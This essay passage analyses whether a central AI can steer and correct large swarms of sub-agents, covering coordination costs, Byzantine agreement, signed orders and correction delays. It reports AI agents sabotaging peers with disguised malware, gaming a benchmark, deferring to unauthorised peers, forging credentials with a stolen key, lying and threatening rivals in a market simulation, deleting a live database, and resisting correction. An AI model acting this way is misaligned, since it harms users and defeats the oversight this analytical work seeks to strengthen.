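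The alternative to a chain is a centre that deals with every worker itself. Suppose each worker and manager sends a 200-word report every ten minutes. In the example tree, the centre receives 2,000 words from its ten managers, which a person reading 200 words a minute could just finish in time. If the centre read reports from all 1,000 workers instead, it would have 200,000 words to read in the same ten minutes. The tree's centre therefore reads 99% less, but it misses whatever the managers' summaries leave out.

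An AI centre can read much faster, but its load also grows with the number of agents. *SSR* (2026) measured one small part of this load, choosing which agent should receive a task. With 10 agents to choose from, their descriptions and the task took up 771 tokens, the pieces of words that models read. With 1,000 agents, this rose to 63,645 tokens, and each choice took 2.6 seconds instead of 0.7. At that speed, a centre assigning 1,000 tasks one after another would need about 44 minutes.

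When a search program first narrowed the 1,000 agents to a shortlist of ten, the model needed only 767 tokens and 0.8 seconds per choice, or about 13 minutes for 1,000 tasks. The centre gets no information about the 990 agents the program left out. Both methods cover only the choice of an agent, and following what 1,000 agents do afterwards takes far more reading.

### What a centre costs and what it catches

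*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT, is the most detailed comparison of central and other arrangements. The researchers tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and arrangements, giving each arrangement the same total computing budget. The tasks included financial analysis, web research, programming, and planning in Minecraft.

| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Extra turns compared with one agent | Error amplification |
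|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | none | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 58% | 17.2 |
| Peers that debate | 47.7% | 263% | 7.8 |
| Agents under an orchestrator | 46.3% | 285% | 4.4 |
| Orchestrator with links between peers | 45.2% | 515% | 5.1 |

The last column estimates, from the tokens in the agents' records, how much extra work coordination failures cause. The 17.2 does not mean that independent agents made 17 times as many mistakes, and it is hard to interpret because those agents never coordinated. When Kim and colleagues counted failed tasks instead, the amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3. The token-based measure also did not significantly predict success by itself once they took other factors into account.

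Single agents failed to use information they already had in 16% to 25% of cases, and a central orchestrator reduced this to 8%. But adding direct links between the sub-agents raised failures such as misread messages and conflicting assignments from 1.8% to 12.4%. Sub-agents that take direction from both an orchestrator and their peers may therefore be harder to steer than those with only one source of instructions.

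Whether a centre helped depended on the task. In financial analysis, agents under an orchestrator did 81% better than one agent, because they could study company filings, news and operations separately. In Minecraft planning, they did 50% worse. One agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the item in three turns, so splitting the job only added messages.

Kim and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models in a test of web research. Strong sub-agents improved the results more than a strong orchestrator did. With Anthropic's models, a weak orchestrator directing strong sub-agents solved 42% of the tasks, compared with 32% when every agent was strong. A company that wants the best results for its money might therefore put a weak model at the centre to direct stronger ones, but that model would be poorly equipped to predict what its sub-agents will do.

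The number of turns grew faster than the number of agents. For *n* agents, the fitted formula is 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724, so doubling a large group would more than triple the turns. The formula predicts 157 turns for 10 agents, while a single agent took 7. It would give about 400,000 for 1,000 agents, but Kim and colleagues tested groups of at most nine, too few to support that forecast.

Other studies also found that small groups were the most efficient. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had groups of 1 to 32 agents build web applications. Groups of about eight used the fewest tokens per agent, and larger groups used more. Token use does not measure the quality of the applications. Wu and colleagues also tested a system in which a coordinator directed specialists. It produced results about as good as those of other systems and used a similar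 number of tokens, but took longer. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) found no significant gain in machine-learning work from letting a strong agent delegate, or from running three agents that could message one another.

The agents in these experiments were trying to help. A centre with destructive sub-agents would have to do the same coordination and also check whether its orders had worked, so the measured overhead is probably closer to a minimum.

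### An appointed chief executive

Anthropic tested whether putting an agent in charge makes a difference in larger groups. Swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy browser game. Some swarms received only an instruction to form teams, while others received a list of teams to form, such as programmers, artists and play testers. In a third version, the researchers named one agent chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. The choice of instructions made little difference, and all the games were bad.

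This is only weak evidence that leaders are useless. All three kinds of swarm failed at the task, which could have hidden a modest benefit from leadership. The experiment suggests that giving an agent the title of leader adds little if the agents lack the skill to work together.

The choice of model mattered more. Swarms of 80 agents proposed 876 changes to the shared code when running on Sonnet 4.6 and 980 when running on Opus 4.6, but few were accepted. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by each working almost entirely in their own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents shared files extensively and still got most of their changes accepted.

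Both ways of avoiding conflict have a drawback for a centre. Agents that keep to their own files are easier to redirect one at a time, but the centre must send each one a separate order when a change affects the whole project. If agents share files, they can pass new directions to one another, but they can also pass on any mistakes in them.

### A thousand agents without an orchestrator

The designers of some of the largest experiments of 2026 removed the central orchestrator because they thought it could not keep up. *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft paper, ran up to 1,024 agents that chose their own work. Every agent received the same instructions. Each looked at what the others had done, announced which part it would take, did the work, tested it and merged it into the shared project.

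The agents had six hours to recreate pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats, without seeing its code. One agent produced a version that passed 34% of the tests, 128 agents reached 51%, and 1,024 reached 55%. Using eight times as many agents added only four percentage points. Still, larger groups did better even at a size where Kim's formula would predict an enormous coordination overhead.

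Cursor had the opposite experience when it first tried agents of equal rank. Zhan and colleagues gave their agents better tools for announcing work and resolving conflicts, and may also have had a more suitable model. They compared different sizes of the same leaderless system, so their results do not show whether an orchestrator would have done better or worse.

The agents created some central roles themselves. In the group of 1,024, several became integrators, which merged other agents' work. In the group of 128, two agents agreed on a procedure for merging code and others adopted it. After some failures, workers changed the procedure so that one agent could update, test, check and merge another's work without handing it back. The change was sensible, but it also altered which agents could approve work without any centre having agreed to it.

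*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that leaderless groups can break down when every agent holds part of the answer. The study split data among up to 100 agents and let them decide how to communicate. On the easiest tasks, such as finding the largest number, groups of 100 agents using the best of three models still succeeded more than 40% of the time. On harder tasks, such as sorting all the data, groups of 50 or more never succeeded. The agents passed on some of the necessary information but failed to combine it. The models were weaker than the one Zhan and colleagues used, and newer ones may do better.

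The difference between the tasks suggests that a large group could find its highest error rate without a centre, since that only requires a simple comparison of the agents' answers. Rearranging all their assignments so that no two conflict could be harder, because every agent may have to take account of every other.

*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Meta that limits how much each agent has to read. Agents publish their findings in a shared database and search it when they need something. Each search returns only a fixed number of results, however large the group is, and findings that other agents have built on rank higher. In a test of finding contradictions in software manuals, one agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 found 11% of them and a group of eight found 58%. For the same amount of computation,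 the system did better than one with a central coordinator, and it kept improving up to 128 agents.

It also kept working when agents failed. A group that lost one agent did about as well as a group that started with one fewer, because the lost agent's findings were still in the database. Such a database would also help a destructive group survive the loss of its leaders, as the July agents did.

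A centre would have trouble giving orders through this database, because agents do not see who wrote a message. An instruction from the centre would look like any other finding, and agents would see it only if it matched their search. But a centre that controlled the search program could influence all the agents at once by changing which findings appear first, although this would be a poor way to redirect one particular agent.

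## Whether subordinates obey and believe an order

Even if a central AI chooses a good order and sends it in time, the order works only if the sub-agent is willing to follow it and believes it came from the central AI. A sub-agent may know that the central AI wants it to stop deleting files but carry on because its task isn't finished. Another may be willing to stop but ignore the order because it suspects a forgery.

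By the time a correcting order arrives, the sub-agent already has a task, habits from its training and often the example of its peers. Any of these can make it less likely to obey.

### Three agents with incompatible tasks

An experiment by Anthropic shows how forcefully agents will pursue a task when something gets in the way. The researchers had seen similar behaviour in real use. They told three copies of the same model to rewrite one program on a shared server, each in a different programming language. At most one could succeed, and none knew about the others at the start. Each run lasted four hours, and the researchers did 120 runs per model.

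Every model tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents protected their own work and sabotaged the others' with increasingly aggressive malware, some of it disguised as another agent's work. One agent running on Mythos Preview recognised that locking the others out might harm real colleagues, but weighed this against an endless fight that would make the server unusable.

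Anthropic counted a run as settled by *force* if one agent locked the others out, by *passivity* if all but one refused to continue, and by *truce* if all three agreed on a way to end the conflict. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

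In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their malicious software, explained that their instructions conflicted, and asked for a human to step in. This is about the best outcome a central AI could hope for, since the three agents could not all have succeeded, however obedient they were.

But the 98% figure measures only how the runs ended. In some Mythos runs, one agent won by force before reversing what it had done, and Anthropic notes that its more capable models can act forcefully faster. A truce after an hour of sabotage may come too late to protect any customer records on the server.

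The agents also settled some conflicts without asking anyone. In several Mythos 5 runs, they held a contest over which language produced the fastest program. The agent working in Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but would probably favour Rust. When it won, the other two gave up the tasks their user had assigned. If a central AI had assigned those tasks, a deal between its subordinates would have overruled two of its three orders.

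This experiment had no central AI, so it doesn't show whether the agents would have obeyed a correction. It does suggest that a correction could fail if sub-agents can't tell who sent it. These agents treated interference as hostility, and an order that blocks a task looks a lot like interference when the sender is unknown.

### Trained to defer to other agents

Many of the July agents had almost the opposite problem: they gave up or risked their own tasks because other agents asked them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists agents adopting one another's goals as one of four patterns of behaviour that contributed to the attack.

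OpenAI describes an agent that planned to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. The agent noted that its instructions covered only the target in its test, and it paused. A second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent called this an authorisation and went ahead, although the second agent had no authority to give one.

Orders to wait also worked. When JAN183411, which became a leading coordinator, asked the others to hold off while it prepared to copy a dataset, one agent reasoned that it should wait for a "GO" and ask permission.

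Some agents deferred even when they had a lot to lose. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent called EARLY[big], which had a very large budget left when other agents asked it to end its run for an experiment. It worried that it would lose its own chance of passing. After they told it to go ahead, it concluded that its chances were probably close to zero anyway and that the sacrifice was rational. KAM1196A, the agent that tried to put off a risky experiment, had first agreed to it, thinking "We should obey collective."

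OpenAI traces part of this behaviour to training. Its models learn to start a small number of sub-agents, hand work to them and exchange messages through an official tool. OpenAI says in its technical report that some agents in training improvised other ways to communicate when that tool was switched off, and that training reinforced the habit. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level during one training run that contributed to the internal model, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

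This explains the agents' communication better than their obedience. According to Anderson, OpenAI takes the broader view that training models to work as sub-agents under an orchestrator played an important part in making them defer to other agents. An OpenAI researcher suggested to Wijk and colleagues that training in collaboration could explain why agents accepted assignments, which may be the same idea. Investigating this was outside the scope of their work.

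The explanation is plausible because a sub-agent in training earns its reward by doing what another agent asks, and nothing in that training requires it to check whether the other agent is entitled to ask. *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize*, an essay on LessWrong, proposes a related cause for the self-sacrifice. Training normally favours whatever raises an agent's own score, so behaviour that lowers it needs an explanation. If OpenAI rewarded agents for their group's result, they could have learned to give up their own reward when the group gained more.

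Anyone outside OpenAI who wanted to test either idea would have to train two versions of a model, one with this kind of teamwork and one without, and compare them. Other companies' models offer a partial check. Anderson notes that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated without permission during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, though less egregiously. He thinks Anthropic probably uses similar training. If it doesn't, agents may be learning to band together simply because it helps them succeed, which he would find more worrying.

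### Deference works for anyone

A central AI needs sub-agents that follow its orders, but sub-agents that follow orders readily will also follow a coordinator nobody appointed. Suppose 90% of 1,000 sub-agents act on any order that looks official. Either a genuine correction or a forged one would then redirect 900 of them. Training that cuts the figure to 20% would reduce the number that a forger could redirect to 200, but the central AI could also redirect only those 200.

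Training agents to resist one another has had side effects. Anderson reports that after Anthropic trained Claude in business tasks and in resisting hostile agents, the model lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated market where AI models run competing businesses. Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared. Anderson also expects that agents trained to withstand exploitation may hold more firmly to their current goal, which would make them less *corrigible*, meaning less willing to accept correction or shutdown from those entitled to order it.

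A sub-agent's judgement provides some protection against an illegitimate central AI. OpenAI found agents that read the message board, judged the activity unethical and declined to join. A few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

However, a sub-agent can't judge an order well when it can't see what the order is for. In the espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a hacking group had Claude divide the attack into harmless-looking pieces and give them to other copies of Claude. A sub-agent that would have refused the whole job could still carry out its piece.

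The way out of the dilemma is to make obedience depend on who gives the order. OpenAI is building training environments that teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, and to keep to their original task and permissions when peer agents try to persuade them otherwise. Some of this work began before the attack. In March, OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) introduced training tasks that teach a model to prioritise the most trusted source when instructions from safety policies, developers, users and online information conflict.

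A sub-agent would presumably trust a peer's note on a message board as little as information found online, which ranks lowest. An orchestrator is harder to rank. It is an AI that passes on somebody's wishes, so the sub-agent has to trust it more than a peer but perhaps less than the people who started the run. In the example tree, a worker gets every order from a sub-manager two levels away from the centre. If a worker ranks sources only by what kind of agent they are, it will trust a captured sub-manager as much as an honest one.

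Anderson cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that a group of agents can fail to be corrigible even when each agent is. This could happen if the agents have a standing instruction to finish any job that another agent drops. Suppose the centre tells agent A to stop deleting files, and A stops. Agent B notices the unfinished job and takes it over. Every agent has obeyed every order it received, but the deletions continue until the centre gives the same order to all of them or withdraws the standing instruction.

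### Corrections that arrive late

Orchestrators already have the means to correct a sub-agent while it works. OpenAI's developer documentation lists tools that let the main agent message a running sub-agent, wait for it or interrupt it. But nobody seems to have published a test from 2025 or 2026 of how often sub-agents comply when such a message contradicts their original task. This is a serious gap because steering consists largely of such messages.

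The closest evidence comes from conversations between a model and a single user. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues split complete instructions into pieces and revealed them over several messages. Average performance across six kinds of task was 39% lower than when the models received everything at once. The models tended to attempt a full answer too early and then rely on it too heavily, and they usually did not recover once they had gone wrong.

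The later messages in that study only added details, and the models were willing to use them. A correction that contradicts the original order is harder to follow. But the models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones work on far longer tasks, so they may well handle late information better.

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), by Arike, Donoway and colleagues, found that agents could also be very persistent in pursuing a goal. The researchers gave each agent a goal and then put it in situations that encouraged a different one. The best agent kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, though every model drifted to some extent. Such an agent is hard for its peers to lead astray, but it might also be hard to correct unless it distinguishes between pressure from its surroundings and a new order from the central AI.

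A sub-agent can also comply superficially, changing its next action but keeping its mistaken belief, as the orchestrators that Wang and colleagues studied often did. A sub-agent that believes customer records are old test files may stop deleting them when told to, then delete the next batch. A correction that includes the reason ("these files belong to customers") is more likely to last than one that only forbids the action.

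The July agents often corrected one another, with mixed results. One gave up its plan to email a researcher after a single veto. Another complained on the board that a peer's programs were blocking its own and that the peer had ignored its requests to pause. These corrections came from agents with no authority, and the agents that received them had already left their assigned tasks, so both cases provide little evidence about how sub-agents would respond to a legitimate central AI.

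A proper test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could start a sub-agent on a long task, let it finish a tenth, half or nine-tenths of the work, and then have the orchestrator send an order that makes the rest unnecessary. They could vary whether the sub-agent's peers keep working, and whether the order comes from the orchestrator or from a peer that claims to speak for it. They could then measure how many agents change course, how many steps they take first, and whether they later return to the old task. Ideally, agents would follow nearly every genuine order and almost no false ones. Researchers would need to measure both rates, because agents that obey everyone would also follow the genuine orders.

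### The Byzantine generals

Even a willing subordinate has to determine which orders are real. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease described a strict version of this problem in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). In their example, generals surround a city and communicate only by messenger, and some of them may be traitors. The traitors represent machines with *Byzantine faults*, which may behave in any way, including sending different false messages to different receivers.

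One general is the commander and the others are lieutenants. The commander orders an attack or a retreat. A good procedure has to meet two conditions:

1. All loyal lieutenants follow the same order.
2. If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant follows the order the commander sent.

With one commander, two lieutenants and one traitor, no procedure can meet both conditions. Suppose the lieutenants compare notes after hearing from the commander. Lieutenant 1 has received the order to attack, but Lieutenant 2 reports an order to retreat. There are two possible explanations:

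| Traitor | What happened | What Lieutenant 1 receives |
|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 2 | The commander told both to attack, and Lieutenant 2 lied about it | "Attack" from the commander, "retreat" from Lieutenant 2 |
| Commander | The commander told Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat | "Attack" from the commander, "retreat" from Lieutenant 2 |

Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages whether the traitor is the commander or Lieutenant 2, so it must make the same decision in both cases. If Lieutenant 2 is the traitor, the commander is loyal and the second condition requires Lieutenant 1 to attack, so Lieutenant 1 must always attack when it receives these messages. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 that hears "retreat" from the commander and "attack" from Lieutenant 1 must always retreat. But if the commander is the traitor, it can order Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant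 2 to retreat. Both lieutenants are loyal and each follows its order, so the first condition fails. More rounds of messages don't help, because a traitor can keep lying.

Adding a third lieutenant solves the problem. The commander sends an order to each lieutenant, each lieutenant repeats it to the other two, and each then follows the majority of the three versions it has. If one lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant gets the true order from both the commander and the other loyal lieutenant, and these two versions outvote the traitor's. If the commander is the traitor, the three loyal lieutenants honestly report what they received, so they all have the same three versions and reach the same majority. The procedure takes nine messages.

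In general, a group needs at least 3*m* + 1 members to cope with *m* traitors. Lamport and his co-authors proved this by reducing large groups to the case of three. If 999 machines could cope with 333 faulty ones, then three generals could each simulate 333 machines and so cope with one traitor, which is impossible. A fleet of 1,000 machines, including the one that gives the order, can therefore tolerate at most 333 faulty ones.

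In a fleet of 1,000 machines, the original procedure needs 998,001 messages per order to cope with one faulty machine and about 995 million to cope with two. Later procedures need far fewer.

The example tree lacks even this protection, because the theorem assumes that machines can compare what they received, and each worker in the tree receives orders from only one sub-manager. A captured sub-manager can therefore send its ten workers any orders. Links between workers would fix that by letting them compare orders, but workers could also use the links to spread destructive behaviour, as the July agents did. A centre could limit this risk by allowing workers to exchange only copies of orders, in a fixed format that can't carry other messages.

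### What agreement leaves unsolved

The two conditions apply only to loyal lieutenants, and voting cannot control what a traitor does. Suppose a loyal centre orders all its machines to stop deleting files, and 333 of the 1,000 are faulty. If the procedure works perfectly, the loyal machines all receive the correct order and stop, but the faulty ones can continue deleting files.

Byzantine agreement therefore helps loyal machines keep obeying the central AI by preventing faulty machines from confusing them. It is useful against an outsider who forges orders or a captured manager that gives contradictory ones, but not against a worker that understands its order and disregards it.

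The limit of 333 is also less reassuring for copies of one model. If they share a flaw, probably either almost none or almost all of the 1,000 machines will be faulty, so the procedure will be either unnecessary or useless. A language-model agent can also change sides partway through, and far more than a third of the agents on the July message board joined the attack.

### Signed orders

The impossibility result for three generals holds only if a lieutenant can lie about what the commander said. Digital signatures, like those the July agents began to use, prevent this because signing an order as the commander requires the commander's secret key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature.

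If Lieutenant 2 is the traitor, it can no longer claim that the commander ordered a retreat, because it has no signed retreat order to show. If the commander is the traitor and signs one order to attack and another to retreat, the lieutenants see the conflict when they show each other their orders. They then follow a rule agreed in advance, such as retreating whenever the commander's signed orders conflict.

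Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved that loyal machines can reach agreement however many traitors there are, even if only two machines among 1,000 are loyal, provided nobody can forge signatures. They may need many rounds of messages, because a disloyal commander could give a second signed order to another traitor, which might hold it back and show it to only one loyal machine at the last moment. To prevent this, each machine adds its own signature when it passes an order on, and the exchange continues for *m* + 1 rounds, where *m* is the maximum number of traitors. An order that first appears in the last round must then carry *m* + 1 signatures, so at least one belongs to a loyal machine, which has already shown the order to everyone.

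A loyal centre needs much less than this. It can put its public key in every subordinate before the work starts and sign each order, so each worker can check the signature without a vote. A captured manager then can't change an order on its way down without invalidating the signature. The July agents improvised signatures, but none of their keys traced back to OpenAI.

The captured manager could still withhold the order. A worker that receives nothing can't tell whether the centre has no new orders or someone is blocking them, so the centre would need a second route or a regular signed message that confirms the current order. The manager could also replay an old order that the centre had signed. Numbering the orders prevents this if workers reject any order numbered lower than the latest they have seen.

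The language model shouldn't be responsible for checking signatures, because it may skip the check, as at least one July agent seems to have done. Ordinary software around the model can discard invalid orders before the model reads them. The model may still read a forged order elsewhere, such as in a file, so it also needs training to ignore orders that arrive outside the official channel.

A signature shows that an order came from the centre only if no one else has the centre's signing key. According to OpenAI, on July 13 the agents obtained a signing key belonging to the company's package service and used it to forge administrator credentials. If subordinates can reach the centre's key, they can send each other orders that pass as the centre's, so the centre should keep the key on a machine that none of them can use.

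### Robots with faulty members

Robot swarms face a related problem when they have to agree on a fact instead of an order. In *Blockchain Technology Secures Robot Swarms* (2020), Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo simulated robots that drove over a floor of black and white tiles and had to agree on the share of white ones, while Byzantine robots sent false estimates.

Ordinary methods of reaching agreement cope badly with a member that ignores the others. Suppose 19 robots in a swarm of 20 repeatedly replace their estimates with the average of all 20, while one faulty robot always reports zero. If the 19 start with the same estimate, each round multiplies it by 19/20. After 14 rounds it has fallen below half its starting value, and it continues towards the faulty robot's answer of zero.

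Strobel and colleagues had the robots keep a shared record on a *blockchain*, a database that many machines maintain together so that no single one can rewrite it. A program on the blockchain collected the estimates and excluded those too far from the rest, so the swarm could reach agreement despite the Byzantine robots. The system also prevented a faulty robot from inventing many identities to gain extra votes, a problem that the 3*m* + 1 bound alone does not address.

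In *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (2023), Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo added a rule that a robot must deposit tokens to submit an estimate. The robot gets the tokens back, with a reward, if its estimate fits those of the others, and loses them if not. Robots that keep sending false estimates run out of tokens and can no longer influence the result.

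This method silences faulty robots without a centre having to identify them. But it assumes that most estimates are honest, and a robot with a rare but correct observation could lose its deposit. The swarm will ignore false estimates from a faulty robot that has no tokens, but that robot can still drive into things.

### Language-model teams with faulty members

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared the resilience of different arrangements of agents. It tested six systems on programming, mathematics, translation and judging text. To make an agent faulty, the researchers either rewrote its instructions to have it make mistakes while appearing to do its job, or used software to insert errors into its messages.

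Hierarchies, in which one agent sits above others that can also talk to each other, lost the least performance, at 5.5%. A chain of agents lost 10.5%, and a flat group lost 23.7%. Hierarchies probably did better because the top agent sees more than one version of the work and can reject the faulty one. Huang and colleagues also let agents challenge each other's messages and added an inspector to review and correct them. With these measures, the systems recovered from up to 96% of the errors that the faulty agents had introduced.

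The result favours having a central agent, with some reservations. The study covered only six systems, which differed in more than how their agents were arranged. The faulty agents mostly introduced mistakes, which are easier to deal with than an agent that adapts its lies to its reviewer. It also judged teams by the quality of their final answers, which can be good even when one agent is deleting customer records.

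Deliberate attackers are harder to contain, especially when two of them work together, as in the tests by Hagag and colleagues. Groups may also behave worse without a planted attacker. Anderson cites a study by Shen and colleagues in which organisations of AI agents often acted more unethically than the same model did alone. He reports mixed evidence on whether one bad agent can convert the rest. Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) found that the spread of harmful ideas between agents was easy to contain, but Anderson suspects that researchers struggle to simulate the ideas that would spread in a real swarm. Weckbecker and colleagues (2026) studied influence through hidden associations in otherwise innocent text. A filter for harmful instructions or a signature check would have much more trouble catching this influence, because the text that carries it need not be an order.

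## When damage grows faster than correction

Even a subordinate that would obey a correction does damage until the correction takes effect. The total delay, *T*, is the sum of four parts. *Detection* is the time from the first harmful action until the centre notices, and *decision* is the time the centre then takes to choose a response. *Transmission* is the time the order takes to reach the subordinate, and *effect* is the time the subordinate then needs to stop.

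If harm builds up at a constant rate *r* for a time *T*, the total damage is *D* = *rT*. Suppose a worker wrongly deletes 10 files a minute. The centre takes 30 minutes to notice, 15 to decide and 5 to get an order through, and the worker takes another 10 to stop. By then it has deleted 600 files. Each minute cut from any of these four steps would have saved 10 files.

Some harm feeds on itself, for instance when destructive agents recruit others. If the damage starts at *D*₀ and doubles every *d* minutes, the total is

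*D* = *D*₀ × 2^(*T*/*d*)

With a doubling time of ten minutes, an hour contains six doublings, so the damage grows 64-fold. The table compares the worker that deletes 10 files a minute with a group of agents that has deleted 10 files at the start and doubles its total every ten minutes:

| Delay | Constant rate | Doubling every ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 100 files | 20 files |
| 30 minutes | 300 | 80 |
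| 1 hour | 600 | 640 |
| 2 hours | 1,200 | 40,960 |

For most of the first hour the single worker does more damage, so a centre that goes by the totals would deal with the wrong problem first. It would also underestimate the group's final damage. If it notices after 30 minutes, when 80 files are gone, 640 will be gone by the time the other three parts have taken another half-hour. Saving ten minutes in any part halves the loss, and an alarm that goes off at 40 files instead of 80 saves those ten minutes.

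In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) defines *damage potential* as the harm a failed system could do before a person can correct it. It depends on how dangerous the task is and how long the correction takes. For a weapon, it also depends on how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel. A means of correction can exist and still be too slow to prevent the harm. Scharre's example is a self-driving car with a steering wheel and a brake. An attentive person can use them effectively at low speed, but Scharre thinks they offer only the illusion of control at highway speed in dense traffic.

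### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, a faulty program at the American broker Knight Capital bought and sold shares for about 45 minutes before the company stopped it. Knight lost more than $460 million, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US financial regulator. The company's first estimate, $440 million, is still widely quoted. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

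The program split large "parent" orders into "child" orders for the stock exchanges, much as an orchestrator splits a task. In the days before the failure, a technician installed new software on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code used a counter to detect when a parent order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the code. On August 1, the eighth server therefore kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. The program made over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but it did not pass this on to the program.

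From 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that mentioned the fault, but nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Once trading began, senior staff saw an unusually large position building up in one account. Knight therefore spent most of the 45 minutes deciding what to do. It had no rule for when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market, and its engineers looked for the fault while the program kept trading. Their monitoring tool did not display the limits for each account, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

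In one attempt to fix the problem, the engineers removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which set off the old code on those servers too.

The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, though it didn't build up evenly. A crude rule to disconnect first and investigate later could probably have prevented most of it. The account where the shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. An automatic cut-off there would have stopped them without waiting for a person to decide.

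Scharre describes a crash in which detection was faster still. In 2009 the pilots of Air France Flight 447 took eleven seconds to recognise that they had lost their airspeed readings. The aircraft was flying normally at the time, but they then misunderstood its behaviour, made a series of errors and stalled it. All 228 people on board died.

Knight also had a warning ten months earlier, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. The company fixed that fault without asking whether other systems could send wrong orders. OpenAI's staff made a similar mistake when they repaired the package service and let the tests resume. Most of the delay in OpenAI's case came from detection, which took days.

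### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that a programming agent was doing a routine task for the company on April 24, 2026. PocketOS founder Jer Crane wrote that the agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single command to Railway, the firm that hosted them. The deletion took nine seconds. When asked to explain afterwards, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken.

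No improvement in detection, decision or transmission would have helped here. A person who noticed at once would still have needed more than nine seconds to understand the command and stop it, and the command probably could not have been stopped halfway. The formula for exponential growth does not describe this case, because the damage reached its maximum almost immediately.

The time available for correction depends on how long an action stays reversible. Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that Railway had not required confirmation for the deletion command. Railway later reported that it had recovered the data, and it added a delay to deletions. If a deletion becomes final only after a day, the centre has a day for all four parts of the correction, even though the agent can still make the same mistake just as quickly.

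This remedy works only for actions that someone can hold back. Railway can keep a deleted database for a while, but a payment to a stranger or a published secret is much harder to take back, and a drone strike can't be reversed. Actions like these have to be checked before they happen.

### Machines that lose their link

A drone that loses its radio link can return to its launch point, halt, or carry on with its mission. Its designers have to choose in advance, because nobody can send it new orders once the link is gone.

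Each choice has drawbacks. Returning requires working navigation and enough battery, and a military drone that flies home may lead the enemy to its operators. Halting is easy for a ground robot. A drone with rotors can hover only until its battery runs low and then has to land on whatever is below, and a fixed-wing aircraft cannot hover at all. Carrying on finishes the job, but the centre cannot cancel it.

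When a delivery drone loses contact, returning or landing is usually best, since a late parcel does little harm. In war, the enemy can choose when the link fails. If armed drones turn back whenever they lose contact, the enemy can defeat an attack by jamming the link, without shooting anything down.

Suppose an army launches 100 drones and jamming cuts off 90 of them, about the share that Russian jamming at first disabled in Ukraine. If the disconnected drones carry on instead of returning, all 100 continue to the target rather than only 10. But if the commander then learns that the target is a hospital, the recall order reaches only the 10 drones still connected, and the other 90 attack.

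Armies seem to be choosing drones that continue their missions after losing contact. After Ukraine attacked Russian air bases in June 2025, Ukraine's security service said that some of its drones had lost their signal and used AI to complete their missions along preplanned routes. The builders of China's 96-drone swarm claim a similar ability. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the expected military benefit of autonomous weapons is that they could operate where communications are poor or blocked. Both the Ukrainian security service and the Chinese builders have an interest in making their drones sound effective, and neither gave figures on how often a disconnected drone hit the wrong target.

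Jamming also changes how a drone is controlled. Scharre distinguishes three kinds of human control. A person *in the loop* approves each action before it happens, a person *on the loop* watches and can step in, and when a person is *out of the loop*, the machine acts without supervision. A supervised drone that carries on after losing its link switches from on the loop to out of the loop mid-flight. A military estimating how much damage its supervised drones could do should therefore assume that supervision will fail.

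Scharre argues that an estimate of potential damage should also add up the damage that every identical weapon in use at the time could do, because the same flaw could make them all fail together. He mentions eight F-22 fighter jets whose onboard computers all shut down when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Those aircraft had pilots, but nobody could take over a swarm that had a similar flaw and no radio link.

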